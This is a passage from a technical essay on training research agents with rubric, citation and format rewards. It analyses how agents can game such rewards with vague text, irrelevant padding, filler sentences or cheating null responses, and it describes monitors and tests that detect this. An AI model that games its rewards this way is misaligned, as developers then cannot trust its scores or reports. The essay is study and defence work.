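With the same underlying model, the specialised agent came closer to the reference dates than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, so the specialised agent's search procedure probably helped. It was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format feature, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to date. A run of the specialised agent cost about 5 cents, compared with about $1.50 for Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus. The separate-step monitor missed half the runs, probably because a friendly closing looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious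 only when it appears in most answers.

It is easier to find when a behaviour began during training than to find what caused it. The specialised agent, running on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, identified when self-praise began on HealthBench to within one step, but described it as a format template. A developer who acted on that description would have fixed the wrong part of the reward.

In each of the six test runs, the model exploited a single feature, usually one that leaves an obvious trace in the text. The comparison left out the two runs in which the model never exploited the bias, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm when there is no exploitation.

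## Training research agents on combined rubric, citation and format rewards

A judge that reads only a finished report can't tell whether the agent searched for anything or invented its sources. Developers who train research agents therefore usually add other scores to the rubric score. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, used this weighted sum:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

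Each part of the summed reward ranges from 0 to 1. Training started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and first used 200 example research sessions written by GPT-5.1. During reinforcement learning, the model then wrote eight reports for each of about 9,000 questions, and the software scored every report with the summed reward.

### How each part is computed

The rubric reward is a weighted average of a judge model's scores on each criterion, which range from 0 to 4 and are divided by 4. The criteria come from what Zhu and colleagues call an evidence tree. A language model splits a topic into progressively narrower subquestions and retrieves documents for each. It then uses about five of the narrowest subquestions to write both the research question and its rubric, so that every criterion can be met using the retrieved documents. A rubric has seven criteria on average. About 58% require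 specific facts, and the rest require reasoning, such as a comparison.

All the weights lie between 0 and 1, so no criterion subtracts points for a fault. The model that wrote the rubrics sometimes included negative weights, but GPT-5.1 removed them when it checked and revised the rubrics.

The format part consists of countable checks. The agent earns 0.5 for marking off its final text correctly, 0.2 for including citations, 0.2 for showing its reasoning and 0.1 for making at least one valid tool call. The search part is the number of searches and page visits divided by six, capped at 1.

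The citation part is more complicated:

citations = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × citation format

A cited claim scores 1 if its sources fully support it, 0.67 if they are relevant but support it only partly, and 0 if they don't support it. An uncited claim scores 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. The citation format score depends on whether the citations point to pages the agent actually retrieved, whether the cited passages are long enough to be real claims, how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and how many distinct sources there are. Credit for distinct sources reaches its maximum at six, so B and C gain nothing from having 30 sources instead of A's 12.

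The average claim score has no such protection, so an agent could raise its citation score by writing filler with no citations. Suppose A's agent added ten linking sentences that needed no citation. Each would score 1, and the average would rise from 18/20 (0.90) to 28/30 (0.93).

### The three reports under a weighted sum

A simplified version of this reward shows how its parts interact. Suppose the citation part measures only citation accuracy, all three reports get full marks for format and search, and the rubric consists of the ten presence criteria.

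| | A | B (lenient judge) | B (strict judge) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric × 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Citation accuracy × 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Format and search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

B's lower citation accuracy lowers its reward by 0.04 relative to A, but each criterion adds 0.05, so with the lenient judge one undeserved criterion more than offsets ten additional unsupported claims. With the strict judge, B ranks last. C stays slightly ahead of A with either judge, because its extra claims raise its citation accuracy and no part of the reward penalises irrelevance. Some developers concentrate on improving the judge. *AdvancedIF* (2025), for example, trains a model to check rubrics. Such a judge could remove B's advantage but not C's.

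C's lead of 0.01 looks negligible, but training can magnify it. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares each report with the others on the same question. In its standard form, the size of the update depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the eight reports are like A and four are like C, the average is 0.785 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantage is then +1 for each C and −1 for each A, the same as if C had scored 0.9 and A had scored 0.2. In practice, the eight reports would also differ in how many criteria they met, which would usually change their scores by much more than 0.01. But those differences wouldn't consistently offset the higher citation scores of reports like C.

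The formula also means that a part of the reward has no effect on training when all eight reports get the same score on it. Shao and colleagues, who trained their DR Tulu agent with similar rewards, found that the format score reached its maximum early. Once the format and search scores are both at their maximum, only the rubric score (weight 0.5) and the citation score (weight 0.2) still distinguish the reports.

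### What the DeepRubric experiments tested

Zhu and colleagues evaluated their agent on ResearchQA, on Du and colleagues' benchmark, and on a set of questions about scientific literature from AstaBench. Its average score rose from 60.8 before reinforcement learning to 68.3 after 140 training steps. They also ran shorter tests of 75 steps, changing only how the rubrics were made and keeping the questions and reward weights the same.

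| Source of the rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 64.8 |
| Written from the question and search results | 63.3 |

The evidence tree seems to help, and the benefit doesn't depend on having GPT-5.1 revise the rubrics. The order of the last two rows is surprising, because Shao and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. Their agent averaged 56.7 with rubrics based on search results and 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, though gaps of one or two points may be noise.

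These tests didn't vary the weights, so they give no reason to prefer 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to any other combination.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics could detect errors. They changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports by their trained agent. The evidence-tree rubrics ranked the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics based on search results. The comparison probably favours the evidence-tree rubrics somewhat, because the agent had trained on such rubrics and the questions came from the same pool. The altered reports kept the length and structure of the originals, so the test doesn't show whether either kind of rubric would detect padding.

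Zhu and colleagues report that their agent matched the average score of 68.2 that DR Tulu reached after 1,900 training steps, using about a thirteenth of the computing time. DR Tulu's training continued to 4,000 steps, however, and Shao and colleagues report an average of 69.8 for the finished agent on the same three benchmarks. This comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different subsets of the questions. When people compared 30 pairs of reports from the two agents, they preferred Zhu and colleagues' agent in 12 and DR Tulu in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and called the other 10 ties.

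### Rewriting the rubric during training

Zhu and colleagues keep their rubrics fixed throughout training. Shao and colleagues also start with fixed criteria, which a language model writes from search results, but they add new ones as the agent's behaviour changes. At each training step, they handle each question as follows.

1. The agent writes eight answers.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It proposes up to five new criteria that would separate the better answers from the worse ones.
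3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. The software deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same score. Of the rest, it keeps the five on which the scores vary most.

A new criterion can be positive or negative. A positive one might reward answers for including a relevant study that only two of the eight found. A negative one describes a fault and subtracts points from answers that have it.

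This process could fix the problem with C. If four answers are like A and four are like C, GPT-4.1 might respond to the contrast by adding a negative criterion about the history of refrigeration. With a weight of −1, this criterion would lower C's rubric score from 0.6 to 0.5 and its combined reward from 0.79 to 0.74, below A's 0.78.

The method works only while some answers are free of the fault. If all eight answers were like C, there would be no contrast between them, and GPT-4.1 is instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to every answer. Keeping such a criterion wouldn't help anyway, since a penalty shared by all eight answers doesn't affect their advantages. The method might therefore stop padding from spreading, but reversing padding that had already become universal would be difficult.

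Basing the criteria on search results should also make it harder to earn credit with vague text like B's. Shao and colleagues had a language model classify criteria by whether they state what the answer should say or only name a topic to discuss. About 22% of the criteria written without a search stated what the answer should say, compared with 56% of those based on an initial search and 52% of those added during training.

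To illustrate how negative criteria work, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). The initial rubric's only criterion was to mention the first paper on the subject. Some of the answers contained Python code instead of a survey, a known quirk of Qwen models. When GPT-4.1 could add criteria, it added negative ones about irrelevant code, and such answers became less common. The code was probably not an exploit, since it didn't help meet the criterion. But the experiment shows that the method can catch a fault that whoever wrote the original rubric was unlikely to foresee.

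On the full task, adding criteria during training improved scores modestly. Shao and colleagues compared this approach with training on only the initial search-based criteria for 2,500 steps. The version with added criteria scored up to two points higher on average by the end, and its lead was still growing. The comparison removes the added positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't show how much the negative ones contributed.

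Relevance scores give a little more evidence that negative criteria discourage digressions. AstaBench's literature questions are scored partly on answer precision, which measures how relevant the content is. DR Tulu's answer precision rose from 91.0 before reinforcement learning to 98.8 at the end, while the agent that Zhu and colleagues trained without negative criteria started at 94.2 and finished at 94.0. However, DR Tulu also trained for far longer and on different questions, which could explain the difference.

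### Loopholes and missing criteria

*CARE* (2026) also updates rubrics during training, and it distinguishes two faults. The first is a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting. B's vague remark about maintenance costs exploits a loophole. The second is a new behaviour that no criterion covers, so one needs to be added. C exploits this kind of gap, so rewriting the existing ten criteria would not help.

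*RubricArmor* repairs rubrics before training starts. This avoids using computation to train on a bad reward, but it can't respond to behaviour that first appears during training, such as the Python code. *RubricArmor* describes its approach as complementary to methods that act during training.

Developers can anticipate some faults and guard against them from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats repetitive text and inconsistent use of language as critical violations, and prioritizes checks that a program can run reliably. Such checks suit repetition, which a script can detect by comparing passages, but they would not catch padding like C's.

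### Turning the citation reward off

Shao and colleagues' citation reward is similar to Zhu and colleagues', but it needs many calls to a judge model, which slowed training dramatically. They turned it off after 650 steps, when it seemed to have stopped helping. To check this, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. They concluded that the rubric was responsible for most of the improvement.

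By step 3,350 of the main run, however, citation performance had dropped, and the researchers turned the citation reward back on until training ended at step 4,000. An agent can apparently keep citing well for several hundred steps without this reward, but not indefinitely. On the literature questions, the agent's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% during reinforcement learning, and its recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%.

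The citation reward may also explain why an agent trained with one general rubric for every question improved on only one of four benchmarks. In this earlier test, Shao and colleagues trained the agent for 500 steps. Its score on the literature questions rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but its scores on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Citation precision and recall make up half of the literature score, and the citation reward was active throughout those 500 steps. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better citations, with the general rubric doing little to improve the content.

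### Crediting a criterion only when the evidence supports it

When the reward is a weighted sum of rubric and citation scores, an agent can make up for poor citations by meeting more criteria. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use a method called CaRR, which gives credit for a criterion only if the cited pages support it. They used it to train agents that search for short answers rather than write reports.

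Suppose the question is who designed the oldest bridge in the town where the author of a certain novel was born. A language model breaks this into three facts: who wrote the novel, where that author was born, and who designed the bridge. Each fact becomes a criterion, and the agent has to pass three checks to get credit for each criterion.

1. The response must name the people or places involved, here the author, the town or the designer.
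2. The pages cited in the response must support the fact.
3. The fact must connect to the final answer through other supported facts.

If the agent finds no support for the author's birthplace, it also loses credit for the criterion about the author, because nothing links the author to the bridge. It then gets credit for one criterion out of three. The third check prevents an agent from getting credit for well-documented facts about the wrong person.

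The reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct:

reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

"Correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good its citations are. If another response in the group met all three criteria, a correct response that met only one gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues compared CaRR with a reward that considers only whether the answer is correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, their larger agent scored 17.9% with CaRR and 16.0% with the simpler reward when it could use as much text as in training. When it could use twice as much, it scored 24.8% with CaRR and 18.9% with the simpler reward, which was below the 20.5% it had scored before reinforcement learning. CaRR also beat the simpler reward on the other three benchmarks, for both the larger and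 the smaller agent.

A report on heating costs has no single stored answer, so a developer couldn't use the whole method for it, but the second check would still be useful. Suppose A, B and C got credit for a criterion only when their cited pages supported the relevant passage, and got no separate credit for citation accuracy. If A's six criteria all rest on supported claims, A and C both score 0.6. C loses its small lead because its easy, well-supported claims don't match any criterion and so earn nothing. B gets credit for its vague passages only if the pages it cites support them, though a lenient judge might still accept a page that says costs vary.

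CaRR pools the text of all cited pages before checking the criteria, so an agent could improve its chances of meeting them by citing as many pages as possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the check to at most 20 cited pages per response.

### Which kinds of padding researchers have observed

Zhang and colleagues set the limit of 20 pages as a precaution against an exploit they expected. Zhu and colleagues likewise capped the search reward at six calls to avoid encouraging excessive searching. Neither cap is evidence that an agent had padded its citations or searches. The use of filler sentences to raise the citation score is also a prediction, based on the score's formula.

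Shao and colleagues trained one version of their agent directly from Qwen3-8B, without the initial training on example sessions. It reached a higher training reward than the standard version and made significantly more tool calls, but its benchmark scores were much lower. The search reward can't explain all of these calls, because it stopped increasing after three searches. The researchers suggest that this version may have learned the training judge's preferences, or that the benchmarks' rubrics may reward different things from the training rubrics, but they didn't determine which explanation was right.

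An agent may also search more because its searches are failing. During DR Tulu's main run, the team repeatedly ran out of credit with its search provider, and tool calls rose because the agent kept retrying. A developer who looked only at the number of calls could have mistaken this for reward hacking.

Shao and colleagues say negative criteria can suppress word-for-word copying from sources, but they don't report how often it happened.

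DR Tulu's reports did not keep getting longer either. The total length of its sessions, including text returned by its tools, fell at first, then rose slowly and fell again after thousands of training steps. On the literature questions, its finished answers were less than a third as long as those of OpenAI's agent and averaged 36 citations to the agent's 80. A limit on session length during training may have contributed to this.

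The clearest measured case of responses growing longer under a rubric reward is still the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents it as a case study in exploiting rubrics through verbosity. That model was not a research agent, and a citation score might have discouraged some of the incorrect material it added.

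## Scoring methods meant to resist padding, and how to test them

Adding material that is of no use to the reader should never raise a report's score. If r is a report and u is a useless addition to it, this no-gain requirement is

score(r + u) ≤ score(r)

A method that gave every report zero would meet this requirement, so a good method must also reward useful material.

The table below shows how adding 1,500 words of one type of material to report A affects five kinds of score. The unsupported and irrelevant claims cite new sources. The repetition restates A's 18 supported claims with their original citations. The rubric in the fourth row has one negative criterion, which penalizes irrelevant material.

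| Score | Unsupported claims | True but irrelevant claims | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct sources | rises | rises | no change |
| Citation accuracy | falls | rises | rises, unless the software merges repeated claims |
| Rubric of presence criteria | can rise | no change | no change |
| Rubric with a negative criterion | can rise | falls | no change |
| Recall of a fixed list of necessary facts | no change | no change | no change |

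Only the score in the last row never rises. Each item on the list states what the report should say, so text that doesn't say it earns nothing. A presence rubric's criteria can be loose enough for vague text like B's to meet them. A negative criterion helps only against the fault it names, so unsupported claims and repetition would each need a separate criterion.

The "no change" entries also assume a judge that makes no mistakes. A longer report gives the judge more text to mistake for a missing fact. If doubling A's length made the judge 5 percentage points more likely to credit each of the four missing facts, the expected score would rise by 0.02. Training that compares reports within a group can magnify even a gap that small.

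Some repetition is useful, such as a summary at the start of a long report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* therefore doesn't count recaps and summaries as redundancy.

### A cost for length

Recall of necessary facts gives both A and C a score of 0.6. To put A ahead, the score needs a cost for the reader's time. The simplest is a deduction for every word above some allowance, here 1,500 words:

score = recall − c × (words above 1,500) / 1,000

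The table applies this formula to the invented reports and to a thorough report, which has 4,500 words and states all ten necessary facts.

| Cost c | A | B (lenient judge) | B (strict judge) | C | Thorough report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At a penalty of 0.1, an extra 1,000 words must add one necessary fact to offset the penalty. At 0.2 they must add two, and the thorough report falls behind A even though it is the only one that answers the question fully. The lower penalty already puts A ahead of C, but not ahead of B with the lenient judge. A stricter judge is a better remedy for B than a higher penalty, because B appears to add two facts in 1,500 words and the thorough report really adds four in 3,000. Those rates are the same, so any penalty that puts B behind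 A also puts the thorough report behind A.

A medical benchmark, HealthBench Professional, uses a similar formula. It has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with AI systems. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the rubric score as a fraction and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. With the benchmark's c of 0.0000294, an extra 1,000 characters cost 2.9 points out of 100. On a second benchmark, HealthBench Hard, the report uses a steeper cost of 7.8 points. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, so it lost around 16 points and finished with 25.25.

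This formula has no lower limit on length, so it also gives short answers a bonus. GPT-5.6-sol's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged 1,700 characters, which added about 2 points to its score. An empty answer would get nearly 16 points. The coefficients also don't suit long reports. At six characters a word, even the lower one is equivalent to a c of about 0.18 in the table above, high enough to make the thorough report score below A.

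A length penalty takes almost no computing, but someone has to choose its size. One option is to measure how much a grader rewards length and deduct that amount. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. But some of that rise probably reflects useful content, so deducting all of it would leave a typical model with nothing to gain from a fuller answer.

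*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how misleading such a slope can be. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each of six judges. But three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875, and three sets averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered, and that fuller answers to a question happened to be longer. The long and short sets came from different models, so a length bias could have raised a weaker model's longer answers to the same score. Still, a flat length penalty would have lowered the longer answers' scores even though they were about as good.

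Developers can also tune a system to a benchmark's length penalty. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical agent evaluated on HealthBench Professional. Its final writing stage aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a hard limit of 4,000. The benchmark starts deducting for length at 2,000 characters, and the target range was probably chosen with that in mind. Shorter answers may well suit busy clinicians, but the benchmark's score doesn't measure whether this length is right for them.

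### A cost for irrelevance

A penalty for irrelevant text doesn't penalize a thorough report for its length. Suppose a judge marks each passage as relevant or irrelevant, and the score is recall minus 0.2 times the share of irrelevant text. Half of C is irrelevant, so it loses 0.1 and scores 0.5. A and the thorough report keep their scores of 0.6 and 1.0.

This method requires a judge to read the report at least once more, and the judge may confuse length with padding. Rubric designers try to prevent this confusion through wording. For example, the instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) state that a short response with little in it is "empty, not concise", and that a long response full of useful content is not verbose.

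Clear wording may not be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a judge reviewed eight of its own verbosity scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, and four were wrong. In two of these, it had marked an informative answer as padded, once giving the maximum score of 4 when the reference score was 2. The judge saw the reference scores before writing its explanations, so the explanations may not describe why it erred, but mistaking information for padding would unfairly penalize a thorough report.

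### Comparing paragraphs for repetition

Repetition is easier to define than irrelevance, because the judge doesn't need to know what the reader wanted. Fan and colleagues argue that a judge reading a whole report often misses subtle repetition, so they have it compare two paragraphs at a time. They call the result a redundancy score:

1. Split the report into paragraphs and set aside the first and last, where some repetition is normal.
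2. Form pairs from the remaining paragraphs, up to a maximum of 30 pairs.
3. Have the judge score each pair from 0 (almost everything repeated) to 4 (almost nothing repeated).
4. Average the scores.

The judge must look for repeated points, examples and data as well as repeated wording. It doesn't count a paragraph as repetition if it extends an earlier one, or an example if it is reused to illustrate a different idea.

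Perplexity's reports scored 3.71, OpenAI's 3.52, Qwen's 3.50 and Gemini's 3.15. Perplexity's were by far the shortest and Gemini's the longest, as one would expect if longer reports contain more repetition.

Averaging over pairs can hide a lot of repetition, though. If a model writes ten middle paragraphs that don't overlap and pastes all ten in a second time, the 20 paragraphs form 190 pairs, but only ten are duplicates. The average is 4 × 180/190, or 3.79, which is better than any of the four products. If the software picks 30 of the 190 pairs at random, there is a 17% chance that it picks no duplicates and gives the report a perfect 4. Taking each paragraph's lowest score before averaging would fix this, since every paragraph would score 0 against its copy, but the judge would have to compare all the pairs.

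The average also fails the no-gain requirement when the added material is irrelevant. Paragraphs on the history of refrigeration don't repeat anything in A, so they add pairs that score 4 and dilute any repetition A already had.

Fan and colleagues validated the method on 120 reports from Qwen, each scored by three experts. The judge's redundancy scores differed from the experts' mean scores by an average of 0.31 points. However, the researchers had repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to match these same 120 reports, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge would do on new ones. If most of the experts' scores were near 3.5, a judge that always gave a score of 3.5 would also have a small average error.

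In a second test, the experts ranked three reports for each of 120 questions, and the software produced the same order 61% of the time. Random ordering would match 17% of the time. But the software's ranking combined redundancy with other measures of quality, so this doesn't show that the redundancy score itself was useful.

The cap of 30 pairs keeps the method manageable, since a report with 50 paragraphs has 1,128 pairs even excluding the first and last paragraphs. *TVIR* (2026) instead gives the whole report a single conciseness score from 1 to 10, which takes less computation. The top scores require each paragraph to add something new and relevant. This covers irrelevance as well as repetition, but it relies on the kind of whole-report reading that Fan and colleagues found unreliable.

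### Removing length from a comparison

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, had a length problem before research agents were common. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this regression:

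log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction

The first term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's chances. Because tanh levels off, going from two standard deviations to three matters much less than going from zero to one. The third term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions.

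Suppose φ is 0.6, the other two terms are zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts that the model's answer wins 61% of the time, compared with 50% without the length term.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. Asking for detail still raised the corrected win rate of five of the six models, though some of those gains may reflect better answers. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

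The correction also created a new exploit. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept in full only some that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

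The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's and the win rate on shorter answers.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
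|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression takes almost no extra work once the judge has compared the answers, but it needs hundreds of comparisons, so it suits a leaderboard better than a single report. It also can't distinguish useful length from padding, so its length term would remove part of the thorough report's advantage along with C's.

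Researchers soon used the length-controlled win rate to compare training methods, as in *RainbowPO* (2024). *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) later showed that the judge could still be exploited in ways other than padding. Its "null model" gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Word limits, matched pairs and a judge kept out of training

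A word limit takes even less work to apply, and no report can gain by exceeding it. But a model can still pad its report up to the limit, and a strict limit excludes the thorough report along with C.

Another option is to compare only reports of similar length. *RubricAtlas* did this for 1,607 pairs of reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other. GLM won 60% of its pairs and Claude 52%, although Claude led the overall ranking. Claude stayed first when *RubricAtlas* instead adjusted for length with a regression. The two methods measure slightly different things, and neither gives the one correct ranking. Matching by length would also exclude the comparison between A and C.

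A developer can also evaluate answers with a separate judge that has no rubric and isn't used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel this way, and it preferred the untrained model's medical answers even though the rubric score had risen. Since the model receives no reward from this judge, training can't directly teach it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This method requires extra judgments at each checkpoint. The protection weakens if the developer uses the judge to choose among many checkpoints or training runs, because that selection favours whatever the judge overrates.

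The more serious objection is that judges without a rubric can disagree widely, as they did on the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Criteria written by people are an alternative. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained with a new kind of rubric wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. But the paper warns that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts, and calls for evaluation with independent, human-written criteria.

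### Criteria from many expert reports

Scoring reports against a fixed list of necessary facts works only as well as the list is chosen. *RubricAtlas*, which covers Chinese financial research, builds its criteria from 3,079 reports by analysts at 64 institutions. It sorts the reports into 99 types, such as reports on how oil and gas producers operate and create value. That type is broad enough for the same criteria to apply to different companies.

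For each type, a language model extracts the questions that the analysts' reports address and merges equivalent ones. It normally keeps a question only if at least three reports support it. The model then identifies the results that an answer to each question must deliver, and divides each required result into yes-or-no checkpoints. The final set has 921 questions, 2,784 required results and 8,160 checkpoints.

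Of the 21 analysts' reports on oil and gas producers, 14 address which capabilities give a company an advantage and whether that advantage can last. One requirement for answering this question is a comparison with named competitors on comparable measures. A negative criterion covers reports that give an industry average instead, and they get no credit for the comparison.

The score comes from three steps of averaging:

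- A required result scores the share of its checkpoints that the report passes, or 0 if the negative criterion applies.
- A question scores the average of its required results.
- The report scores the weighted average of its questions, multiplied by 100.

Because scores are averaged in steps, splitting a result into more checkpoints doesn't give its question more weight. Questions that most analysts address have a weight of 10. Rarer questions, which the researchers checked for analytical depth, have a weight of 20.

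The grading procedure also makes padding less likely to influence the judge. The judge first selects the passages that bear on each question, and a program copies them word for word. In the second step, the judge must cite a passage for every checkpoint it marks as passed. C's paragraphs on boiler manufacturers would probably not reach this step. They also wouldn't lower the score, because the negative criteria penalize poor substitutes for analysis, not irrelevant text in general.

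Using a large collection of expert reports affected both the scores and the ranking. In a typical type, a single analyst's report covered 54% of the questions, while ten reports together covered 96%. When the researchers graded the agents only on questions from the one report behind each task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average and the ranking changed considerably, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that take their rubric from one reference report, although the researchers reused existing criteria instead of writing new ones from each report.

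Ten agents used the same search tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 59.5 from one judge and 50.6 from the other. The judges agreed on 85% of checkpoints and ranked the agents similarly (tau = 0.87), although their scores differed by 8 points on average.

The human evidence is weaker. It comes from the first author, a graduate student in finance who helped design the method, rather than from an independent expert. The first author decided 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with them 74% and 72% of the time. The sample deliberately included many cases where the judges disagreed, so agreement on a typical sample may be higher.

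The score also measures completeness, not correctness. A report can pass a checkpoint by giving a false figure, so B could gain from specific but unsupported claims. *RubricAtlas* tested ten general rules for detecting flawed arguments, but left them out of the score because the two judges agreed poorly on them (median kappa 0.16).

The method needs expert reports for every type of question. The researchers suggest planning for about ten per type, but they have tried the method only in Chinese finance. Subjects with few comparable expert reports would need another source of criteria.

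### Deleting analysis and adding text

*RubricAtlas* tested its score by editing 30 reports and regrading them. A useful score should fall when a report loses an analysis, so the researchers deleted every passage that answered one chosen question. They could analyse 27 of these deletions.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the chosen question before deletion | 0.64 | 0.57 |
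| Score after deletion | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Questions whose score fell | 20 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

Scores on questions that shared no deleted passage changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges regraded an unedited report, so the fall was specific to the missing analysis. However, the score did not fall for five to seven of the questions, so a missing analysis doesn't always lower the score.

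The researchers also lengthened the reports, either by adding 40% more text from an unrelated kind of research or by duplicating paragraphs. The table shows the change in score out of 100, minus the change from regrading the unedited report.

| Addition | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

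The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and all four include zero. *RubricAtlas* describes this as no detectable increase, which is accurate but weaker than showing that padding doesn't help. With 30 reports, the test rules out only gains above about 3 points. Across ordinary reports, the association between length and DeepSeek's scores would predict a gain of 3.1 points from 40% more text, and that gain is just inside the interval for irrelevant text.

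A gain of that size could affect the ranking. Claude led GLM by only 2.0 points with one judge and 1.0 with the other, and the agents in third to seventh place were within 1.5 points of each other.

The additions were also quite easy to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test empty text on the right topic, like B's.

### An insertion test with human ratings

An insertion test would be stronger if the padding were subtler, people confirmed that it was useless, and the testers decided in advance how large a score gain is acceptable.

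1. Collect reports from several agents, with a wide range of lengths and scores. Include reports from a model that has already trained on the score, if one exists.
2. Make four longer versions of each report, every one with 40% more text. One gets vague or unsupported text on the right topic, one gets true but irrelevant claims with good citations, and one gets repetition in new words. The fourth gets useful material that the original lacked. Spread the additions through the report and match its style.
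3. Give a sample of the reports to people who know the subject. Each person reads only one version of a report, without knowing which, and rates how well it serves someone who needs the question answered. Remove any padding that makes the ratings go up.
4. Grade every version with the method under test, and grade the original twice.
5. Subtract the original's second score from each longer version's score. The second grading is important because DeepSeek's scores in *RubricAtlas* fell by 2.5 points when it regraded unedited reports. Comparing padded reports with the first scores would have made padding look harmful.
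6. Pass the method only if, for each kind of padding, the upper end of the confidence interval is below the acceptable gain, and if the useful version scores higher than the original.

The acceptable gain from padding should be smaller than the differences the score has to detect. For a benchmark like *RubricAtlas*, 1 point would be reasonable. Its published intervals reach 2.1 to 3.2 points, so the result is inconclusive by this standard. With the same variation in scores, a test would need about 350 reports to give a method with no true gain a 90% chance of passing on one kind of padding.

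The useful version keeps a method from passing just because it penalizes length. Suppose A gets 600 more words and the score is recall minus a penalty of c per 1,000 words. If c is 0.1, padding lowers the score by 0.06, while a useful addition that supplies one necessary fact, worth 0.1 in recall, raises it by 0.04. If c is 0.2, padding lowers the score by 0.12, but the useful addition also lowers it, by 0.02, so the method fails the test even though it resists padding better.

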